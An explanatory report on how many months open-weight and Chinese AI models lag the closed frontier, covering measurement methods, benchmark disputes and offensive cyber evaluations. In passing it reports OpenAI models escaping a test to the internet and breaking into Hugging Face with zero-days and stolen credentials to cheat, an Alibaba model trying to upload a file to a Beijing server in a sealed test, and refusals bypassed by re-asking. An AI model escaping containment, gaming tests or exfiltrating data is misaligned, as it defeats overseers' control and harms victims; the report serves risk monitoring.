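# How far open-weight and foreign AI models trail the frontier, and what that means for monitoring cyber risk

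## Open-weight, closed and foreign models, and why governments watch the gap

A large language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce working software. The most capable ones belong to a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access over the internet and keep the models on machines they control. Other developers publish their models for anyone to download. Most of the best downloadable models are Chinese, and they reach a given level of ability some months after the leading American models. Governments care about that delay because a model that can find and repair software flaws can usually exploit them too, and nobody can withdraw a model once many people have downloaded copies.

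The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date. Here it includes models that only selected customers can use, but not models that developers haven't yet released to any customers, because outsiders can rarely test those.

### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

How a model responds to an input depends mostly on its weights (also called parameters), a long list of numbers. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, describes them as values the model has learned during training, when the developer runs it over a vast number of examples. Anyone who has the file of weights and the machines to run it can use the model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its file takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI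 model to download*.

A closed model is available only through services its developer controls, such as a website or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests). Because every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can monitor use, filter requests, ban customers, fix safeguards that people find ways around, and withdraw the model.

Anthropic did most of these things with a single model in 2026. Before Fable 5 launched, the company and outside testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts at "jailbreaking", meaning tricks that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Then on 12 June the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country.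 Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that it complied by disabling Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every customer. The company thought the order unjustified because the only evidence it had received concerned a narrow jailbreak that turned up minor flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned at the end of the month. Anthropic was therefore able to withdraw, and later restore, a product with hundreds of millions of users.

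This kind of control is imperfect, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. But a developer that discovers a way around the safeguards on a closed model can respond.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer's filters, monitoring and account bans don't apply to downloaded copies. The model is still trained to decline harmful requests, but users can remove that training by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own examples, and then share the altered copy. Often they don't need to. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The paper calls the risk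 of misuse from releasing a highly cyber-capable model persistent and irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern open-weight models, also starts from the fact that nobody can recall them. Removing a model from the website that hosts it achieves little once people have copies, and some developers never relied on a website. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

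Hardware limits this somewhat. An ordinary PC cannot run Kimi K3, and NTIA noted in 2024 that people who use very large models tend to rent space in commercial data centres, where a legal demand is more likely to work. It is unclear how long that limit will hold for any given capability. Meta says its recent open-weight model runs on two desktop Macs.

An "open-weight" model is also less open than an "open source" one. Moonshot, for example, published K3's weights but not all of its training data or training process. Many developers attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but criminals will ignore it, and NTIA notes that such terms are hard to enforce. Developers can also give the weights to vetted researchers before releasing them to the public, but the public release is what matters for misuse.

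### What open release is good for

The case for publishing weights is strong, and AISI emphasises it even though its work focuses on risk. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers sends no data to the developer, which matters to a hospital or a bank. The organisation can adapt the model to its own work, or to a language that the original training neglected. It pays only for computing, and the developer cannot change or retire its copy of the model. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices.

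Researchers also depend on open weights, because some safety research involves looking inside a model or altering it. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, recalls that scientists in the United States and China worked on Meta's Llama when it was the best open model, and says they now work on Alibaba's Qwen. He also expects countries without a leading laboratory to build their first national models on somebody else's open weights.

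Open-weight models can also help defenders. In July 2026 a system of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The company's engineers first gave a log of more than 17,000 events to leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from the victim or the attacker. The engineers then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, which kept the stolen passwords in the log inside the company. They reconstructed the attack in hours, when it would normally have taken days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before they need it.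 OpenAI has since disclosed that the attackers were its own models, which had reached the internet during a test and were looking for a way to cheat on it.

That month, companies including OpenAI, Google and Cisco signed a letter urging the US government not to broadly restrict downloadable models. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign.

### Open or closed, American or foreign

Whether a model's weights are public and where its developer is based raise different concerns. The first determines who can control how people use the model, while the second determines which government can pressure the developer and how far customers are willing to trust it. Commentators tend to combine the two by describing Chinese open models as chasing American closed ones, which was a fair description of the leading models in August 2026, judging by Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions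 open-weight push*.

The second worry is about using foreign models. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, listed sensitive data, cybersecurity and reliance on Chinese technology among its concerns about American firms adopting Chinese open-weight models. A month earlier, the Canadian company Cohere said that one of Alibaba's open models had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed environment (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Attackers who want a model for breaking into computers don't share these concerns. They will take the best one available without safeguards, wherever it was made, so whether a model is open matters more for that danger than which country it comes from.

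All four combinations exist as of late 2026.

**American and closed.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models closed. Meta used to publish its Llama models openly, but in April it kept a model called Spark closed. In October it announced its newest closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full.

Several American companies publish open-weight models. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a lesser model than its best, which its AI chief called the most capable American open-weight model to date (Anews, *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition*, 2026). He has also said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology to itself for security and performance reasons. Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI publish models too (PYMNTS, *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion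 parameters (Anews, *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip*, 2026). American open models have had some catching up to do with Chinese ones. Reflection said its model Beam competes with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June (The Standard, *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*).

The main foreign developers of open-weight models are the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. Europe's entry is Mistral's trillion-parameter Large 4, which TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* mentions as a challenger to the Chinese models.

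Some Chinese companies keep their models closed. Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November without releasing the weights. Z.ai had already released a closed model in the spring, and ByteDance and Kuaishou keep their video generators proprietary. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* gives a financial reason: Chinese laboratories have far less investment than American ones, and it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download for free.

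National labels become less clear when developers in one country build on models from another. Japan's Rakuten built its largest model on the weights of China's DeepSeek, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen, which is also Chinese, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* points out.

This affects how to read any figure for "the gap". If more Chinese companies follow Alibaba, the distance between the frontier and the best downloadable model could grow even if Chinese laboratories lose no ground. Beijing may or may not push in the same direction. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has yet to decide how to balance the two.

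### Some terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent. An exploit is a working method, usually code, for taking advantage of that flaw. The difference matters in judging AI models because finding a vulnerability is often much easier than developing an exploit for it.

Attackers most want an exploit to give them arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any instructions on someone else's machine. The break-in at Hugging Face shows how useful this is. The agents submitted a malicious dataset, and two flaws in how the site processed datasets let them run their own code on one of its machines. From there they collected passwords and access keys, and over a weekend they moved into several of the company's internal clusters.

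A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has had no time to fix. OpenAI says its models used zero-days and stolen credentials in this attack. A patch fixes a vulnerability, but it protects only those who have installed it, and attackers can study a published patch to work out where the vulnerability was.

### Today's closed models as a forecast

The leading closed models show what anyone may be able to do some months later. A new capability usually appears first in a closed model, where the developer can enforce safeguards. Later an open-weight model reaches about the same level, and from then on nobody can enforce any safeguards. The time between the two is the preparation window, when defenders can look for and patch their own vulnerabilities, if possible with the closed model's help. This window is short. In offensive cyber skill, AISI puts the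 lag at four to seven months, and *Open-weight models*, a page of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, gives six to seven.

Official documents have discussed using closed models to anticipate the abilities of open ones since at least July 2024, when NTIA published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently, and advised the government to keep watch. But it noted that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so proof that a model is dangerous might come too late to do anything about that model. In the chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA therefore suggested treating closed models' abilities as "leading indicators", since open models were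 likely to show similar ones "within months or years".

NTIA also compared the two kinds of model because it wanted to count only marginal risk, the danger an open release adds to what people can already do with closed models, older open models, or a search engine. A release adds little risk if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, but it may add a lot if they can't.

Forecasts of the gap between open-weight and closed models can be wrong. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI declines to predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Lambert suspects that public tests make open models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. A developer may also reach the same level and decide not to release the weights.

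How useful the warning is depends on how long the lag is, who notices when a closed model acquires a dangerous skill, and what defenders can do in the time left.

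## How to measure a lag in months, and how long it is overall

To measure a lag, take the date a following model came out and count back to the date a leading model first did at least as well on the same test. As a formula:

lag = t − T(S)

Here t is the follower's release date, S is its score, and T(S) is the earliest date on which any leader scored S or more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates this lag for every open-weight model that set a new open-weight record on the Intelligence Index. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles this index by combining scores from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026 and scored 51. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level on 5 March, so the lag was 3.4 months.

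The capability gap is the difference in score between leaders and followers on a single date. When GLM-5.2 appeared, Anthropic's Fable 5 led the index with 60, so the gap was 9 points. On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the leaders' line and the followers' line, and the capability gap is the vertical distance. Either can change without the other. For example, if a leader releases a much stronger model tomorrow, the gap widens at once but the lag stays the same, because the date when the leaders first reached the followers' current level has not changed.

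The formula only works for levels that some follower has reached. If none has, we know only that the lag is at least as long as the time since the leader reached that level. In the summer of 2025, for example, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared models on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and found that no open-weight model had yet matched the advance that OpenAI's o1 models had made 11 months earlier. Leaving such cases out of an average makes the lag look too short, because the levels that take longest to match are the most likely to be missing.

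An unfinished lag can end suddenly. Epoch AI noted in late 2025 that no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which came out that April. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, a little over nine months after o3, and scored slightly higher in Epoch AI's later figures.

People who monitor AI mostly want to know how long followers will take to match today's best models. That requires a forecast, whereas the formula measures past lags. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (July 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind, but if existing trends continued, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 11 months after its release, with a plausible range of 9 to 14. Extrapolating from Moonshot's models alone gave a date in late December 2026. A past lag is therefore only a rough guide to the next one,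 particularly after a leader has made a large jump.

### Putting many tests on one scale

No single benchmark is useful for long, because the best models eventually solve nearly all of it. Evaluators therefore combine many. A plain average of percentages treats ten points on an easy test as equal to ten on a hard one, and it works only if every model has taken every test. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that psychologists developed for scoring exams, avoids both problems.

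The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, uses a simple version. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises towards 100% for easier tasks and falls towards 0% for harder ones. CAISI starts from a large table of which models solved which tasks, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table. It gives equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so that maths, which has three benchmarks, doesn't count for more than abstract reasoning,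 which has one.

The results are easiest to understand as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this model the odds are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to ten times the odds, as in chess ratings:

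odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The 460-point difference gives an odds ratio of 10^1.15, or about 14. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and V4's are 1 to 14, so V4 solves the task about 7% of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, V4 solves it 39% of the time, and if GPT-5.5 solves it 99% of the time, V4 solves it 88% of the time. The same gap therefore matters a lot on difficult tasks and very little on easy ones. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which puts the odds ratio between 11 and 18 if the errors are independent.

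The difference looks smaller across a whole benchmark, because most benchmarks include some tasks that both models solve easily and some that neither can solve. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CAISI's hacking puzzles and V4 an estimated 32%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 96% and 90%.

CAISI's model also assumes that the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every AI, which doesn't fit V4's results very well. V4 tied with GPT-5.5 at 96% on one set of high-school competition problems but trailed it by 33 percentage points on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, so the figure of 800 averages over quite uneven abilities.

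Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks. As scaling01 explains, each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise as ability increases:

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

GPT-5, from August 2025, has an ECI of 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models first appeared in September 2024, which gives a rough way to convert points to months. In the first five months of 2026, the best closed model led the best open-weight model by an average of 8 points, or about seven months of progress at that rate.

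### Two months behind or eight?

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026. DeepSeek's technical report included benchmarks on which V4 was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were both roughly two months old. CAISI ran its own set of nine benchmarks and found that V4 performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

This can happen without anyone making up numbers. V4 did well on both sides' versions of the popular public tests, scoring 90% on GPQA-Diamond and at least 96% on all three of CAISI's maths benchmarks. The differences came from tests that DeepSeek's report did not feature. One was PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. V4 scored 44% on it, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On the non-public version of ARC-AGI-2, V4 scored 46%, against 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5.

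A developer's model can do better on public tests because its training data contains the questions, which researchers call contamination. It can also do better because the developer practised on similar tasks and kept whichever changes raised the score, which is known as hill-climbing. Hill-climbing needn't be dishonest, and the skills it teaches may be real, but they carry over to other tasks less well than the score suggests. A developer also chooses which results to report.

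Outside testers also got the shorter figure. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb put V4 2.2 months behind, level with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 a score of 52 in April, compared with 60 for GPT-5.5 and 54 for the best open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro. Independent testing therefore doesn't remove the disagreement if the tests differ.

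Critics were suspicious of CAISI's result. In *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a Hacker News discussion, one commenter suggested that V4 might simply be well tuned for public benchmarks. The commenter said a less charitable reading was that the US government had found American models best on tests that only it could run. The commenter added that even an honest tester can tilt a comparison by missing more of the bugs that hold back one side's models. A Chinese government laboratory might well have reached the opposite conclusion.

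CAISI responds that it committed to its overall benchmark suite in advance rather than selecting benchmarks by their results. It also ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score to check that the model was working properly.

This answers part of the criticism. Committing to the tests in advance rules out picking those on which V4 happened to do badly, but an evaluator could still have built a suite that suited American models from the start. Trying to reproduce the GPQA score would reveal a broken installation, but it provides little evidence about the tests in which a model uses software tools over many steps. On those tests, CAISI's standard tools and computing limits could suit some models better than others. CAISI also tested V4 on only some of the hacking puzzles and estimated its results on the rest.

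Still, V4 was also far behind on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, not the government. CAISI has since described its hacking benchmark as public, so others can check it. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July, it used a special maths prompt from Z.ai because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A tester trying to make Chinese models look bad would be unlikely to do that.

Other results also support CAISI's. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. These figures come from dividing each benchmark's scores into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measuring how long open-weight models took to reach each step after a closed model had.

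The private figure may be somewhat too high, partly because some developers of closed models may have seen some of the private questions. Also, testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use copies hosted by other companies, which sometimes perform slightly worse. CAISI avoided this second problem by running V4 on servers it controlled. Eight months is probably closer than two to V4's lag in general ability, although two may be fair for someone whose work closely resembles the public tests.

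### Estimates from October 2025 to September 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), which it rounded to three. In May 2026, it reported an average lag of four months for the year so far. This is weak evidence that the lag was growing, because the newer figure is well within the earlier interval and Epoch AI had changed how it calculated the average.

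Both figures are on the low side. In the May analysis, an open-weight model counts as having caught up unless the older closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six, much closer to the seven months implied by the 8-point gap. Epoch also warns that its estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their best models.

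Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14. This is longer than the three-month figure for open-weight models, although both come from the same index and nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight by late 2025. The figures differ partly because the best open-weight model used to be American. Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model for a while in 2024, when Chinese models were further behind. The calculations also differ. For Chinese models, Epoch counted a score within one point as a match, which is a stricter test than statistical significance. It also measured the lag every day, so a model released four months behind is counted as five months behind a month later if nothing better has replaced it.

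CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. That lag is two months shorter than V4's, but CAISI changed the tests between the two assessments, so the difference doesn't establish that China gained on America. The July results table no longer includes ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest results. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, about the same as V4 and well below Opus 4.6. Z.ai, by contrast, had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

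Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue against using the same benchmarks for every year, because a benchmark becomes uninformative once models have mastered it. They divide recent history into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to catch up with the first closed model of each. In the era of reasoning models it took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, using mostly different tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues admit that they chose the eras, models and benchmarks partly by taste, which is a weakness of their approach.

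The newest overall estimate comes from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which used data up to 1 September 2026 from the research nonprofit METR. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and open-weight models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a narrower test that month, of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

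| Date | Followers | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open-weight models | ECI, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 3 |
| Late 2025 | Chinese models | ECI, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's suite (CAISI) | 8 |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models | ECI, average for 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Spring 2026 | Open-weight models | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
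| Spring 2026 | Open-weight models | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's suite (CAISI) | 6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2–1.6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Preliminary ECI (scaling01) | 4.4–5.3 |
| August 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | Four agent benchmarks (Cloutier and colleagues) | 4.8 and 6 |
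| September 2026 | Open-weight models | METR task lengths (Tom's Hardware) | 4.4 |

Most of these estimates lie between three and eight months, and six months is a reasonable central figure for overall ability in mid-2026. The estimates of three or four months depend heavily on public tests or on lenient definitions of catching up, while the longest estimates come from private tests that may exaggerate the lag.

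It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues think the time to catch up halves with each era, and yaroslavvb shows the lag on the Intelligence Index falling from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. But on the 17 benchmarks, both public and private, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. The trend depends heavily on the starting point, because DeepSeek's V3, the model behind the ten-month figure, came out only a few weeks before R1.

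### How far the gap varies within one model

Kimi K3 caused the most excitement of any open-weight release in 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by 6 to 12 months. After the release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, put the gap at "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

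The same model, K3, was far behind at mathematics. The Decoder reported that it scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, while some American models scored close to 90%. According to scaling01, K3 also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old, on FrontierMath. So in July 2026, K3 was ahead of the frontier on one test and more than seven months behind it on another.

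Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. These results don't settle how far K3 trails the frontier, because 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested either vision or agent tasks, and scaling01 points out that none tested cyber skills and none was a serious test of mathematics. The Intelligence Index has a milder version of this problem, with 58% of its weight on agent tasks and short coding problems. That may be why K3 looked less than two months behind on the index but about five months behind on the ECI.

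K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October, shows a similar spread. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, printed Moonshot's full table of scores. These are some of the general ones, in percent:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon (long software projects) | 51.7 | 42.5 | 46.3 | 45.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 65.7 | 58.2 | 66.4 | 57.9 |
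| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 94.2 | 96.1 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Program Bench (programming) | 31.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 53.5 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 39.4 | 65.8 | 60.9 | 55.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 38.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 | 40.0 |

On SWE Marathon, K3.1 Pro scored higher than all three closed models, so it had no lag behind them. On HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, all three were at least 15 points ahead, so finding the date when closed models were at K3.1 Pro's level would require a comparison with an older one. On the two Terminal-Bench tests, K3.1 Pro was within a point of Opus 5.5 on general command-line work but 25 points behind it on scientific work.

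The closed models also differ a lot from one another. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 was only two points ahead of K3.1 Pro, while GPT-6 Astra was 30 points ahead. Since the frontier on each test is set by whichever model is best at it, a trailing model has to match several leading models to catch up on every test.

These are the developer's own numbers, and V4 is a reason to be careful with them. Agent Arena, which rates models using signals from real users' sessions, such as complaints, praise and failed commands, ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall. The earlier K3 may have outscored Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable 5 for everyday work.

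For monitoring, the spread in lag across skills matters more than the average. A government that wants to know when attackers will have a particular skill should measure the lag on that skill, because it can't infer that lag from a model's general score or from a headline about a website-building contest.

### Other choices that move the number

Developers often offer a model through an API before they publish its weights. For misuse, the lag should be measured to the date the weights are published, because the developer controls the model until then. Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July, with the weights promised for 27 July. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro's weights were released on 5 November, 12 days after the model launched. So far, the choice of date changes the lag by less than half a month. It would matter much more if a company sold access for half a year before releasing the weights.

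The length of a lag depends on the date it is measured from, because closed models often exist for months before the public can use them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected customers had it from 7 April. Fable 5 came out in June. On the ECI, scaling01 estimates 161 for Mythos Preview and gives Fable 5 a score of 160. The lag of a follower that reaches 160 will therefore be about two months longer if it is measured from when customers got Mythos Preview instead of from Fable 5's release, and another six weeks longer if it is measured from when Anthropic's staff got access.

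Disagreements about the gap often come down to when the count starts. In the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one person put the gap at under two months, excluding Mythos. Another replied that Anthropic had had Mythos since February, and that this alone made the true gap about six months. For advance warning, the best starting point is usually the day outsiders can first test a model, even if only a few have access. The time before that is useful to a government only if the developer tells it what the model can do.

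CAISI's May chart covered only publicly released models, while its July results included Mythos Preview. Including Mythos Preview doesn't change GLM-5.2's lag in months, because GLM-5.2 was far below that level, but it makes the gap in points look larger.

Some people also argue that American companies spend longer on safety testing, which would make followers look closer than they are. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, whereas the delay between Mythos and Fable 5 was about 114 days.

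The measured lag depends on which leading model the follower is compared with. The top score rises in steps, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. On the ECI, Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The standard formula counts from the stronger model, GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 months, compared with 5.3 months from GPT-5.3-Codex.

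Measuring the lag from a single release can mislead, because the model may be unusually good or its developer may have been lucky with the timing. Evaluators can also draw a trend line through each side's record-setting models and measure the distance between the lines. For Kimi K3, this raised the lag to 2.9 months on the Intelligence Index and 6.1 months on the ECI. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they depend less on which models came out recently, but acknowledges that they can hide a real change of pace. A monitoring team would do well to keep both figures, because the trend line is better for planning and a release far above it is a reason to revise the plan.

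Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index should never go into the same lag calculation, because the index gets harder when the company replaces its tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52 in April but was listed at 44 by July, although the model had not got worse. The company replaced its tests again after Mozilla collected its data.

**The lag is longer for models that run on modest hardware.** According to Mozilla figures reported by Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points below. That is a much bigger gap than a four-month lag would suggest. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. An attacker with little money may therefore be several months further behind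 than one who can rent a data centre.

### Foreign models from outside China

Almost all published lag estimates for foreign models are for China, and information on other countries is patchy. In December 2025, Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* rated the top Chinese models above every open model from American companies and France's Mistral.

By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's data, the French model Mistral Medium 3 trailed the frontier by about eight months. Mistral released it in May 2025, only through an API, and it had an ECI of 134.2 in Epoch's October 2025 figures. OpenAI's o1-preview had passed that level in September 2024. DeepSeek had released a stronger open-weight model six weeks before Mistral Medium 3 came out.

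This is a single closed model from a year and a half ago, and Mistral has since released the much larger Large 4. There is even less data for some other developers. Epoch AI's table from late 2025 lists Command R+, an open-weight model from the Canadian company Cohere, without an ECI score. As long as Chinese open-weight models stay ahead of the rest, this lack of data matters little for forecasting when a capability will become downloadable, because that date depends on the strongest follower. It would become a problem if a developer elsewhere overtook them and nobody had been testing its models.

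## How far open-weight models trail in offensive cyber skill

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, including restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, in offensive cyber skill. That is about the same as their lag in general ability, but it averages over very different skills. Open-weight models come close to the best closed ones at finding software flaws, but trail further at turning those flaws into working exploits and at carrying out long attacks.

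### Short tasks and one long attack

In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models, which used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 need one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 need three to ten, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

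Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. It did so at all four difficulty levels, so easy tasks that every model solves can't explain the result. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed on par with Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The eight expert tasks are a small sample, but AISI found the same matches on its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens.

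The other test was a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model attempts a multi-step attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. Each model had ten runs, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The results don't show whether GLM-5.2 lacked a hacking skill it needed at that point or failed to keep a long plan going. AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the tasks because it has only a few ranges.

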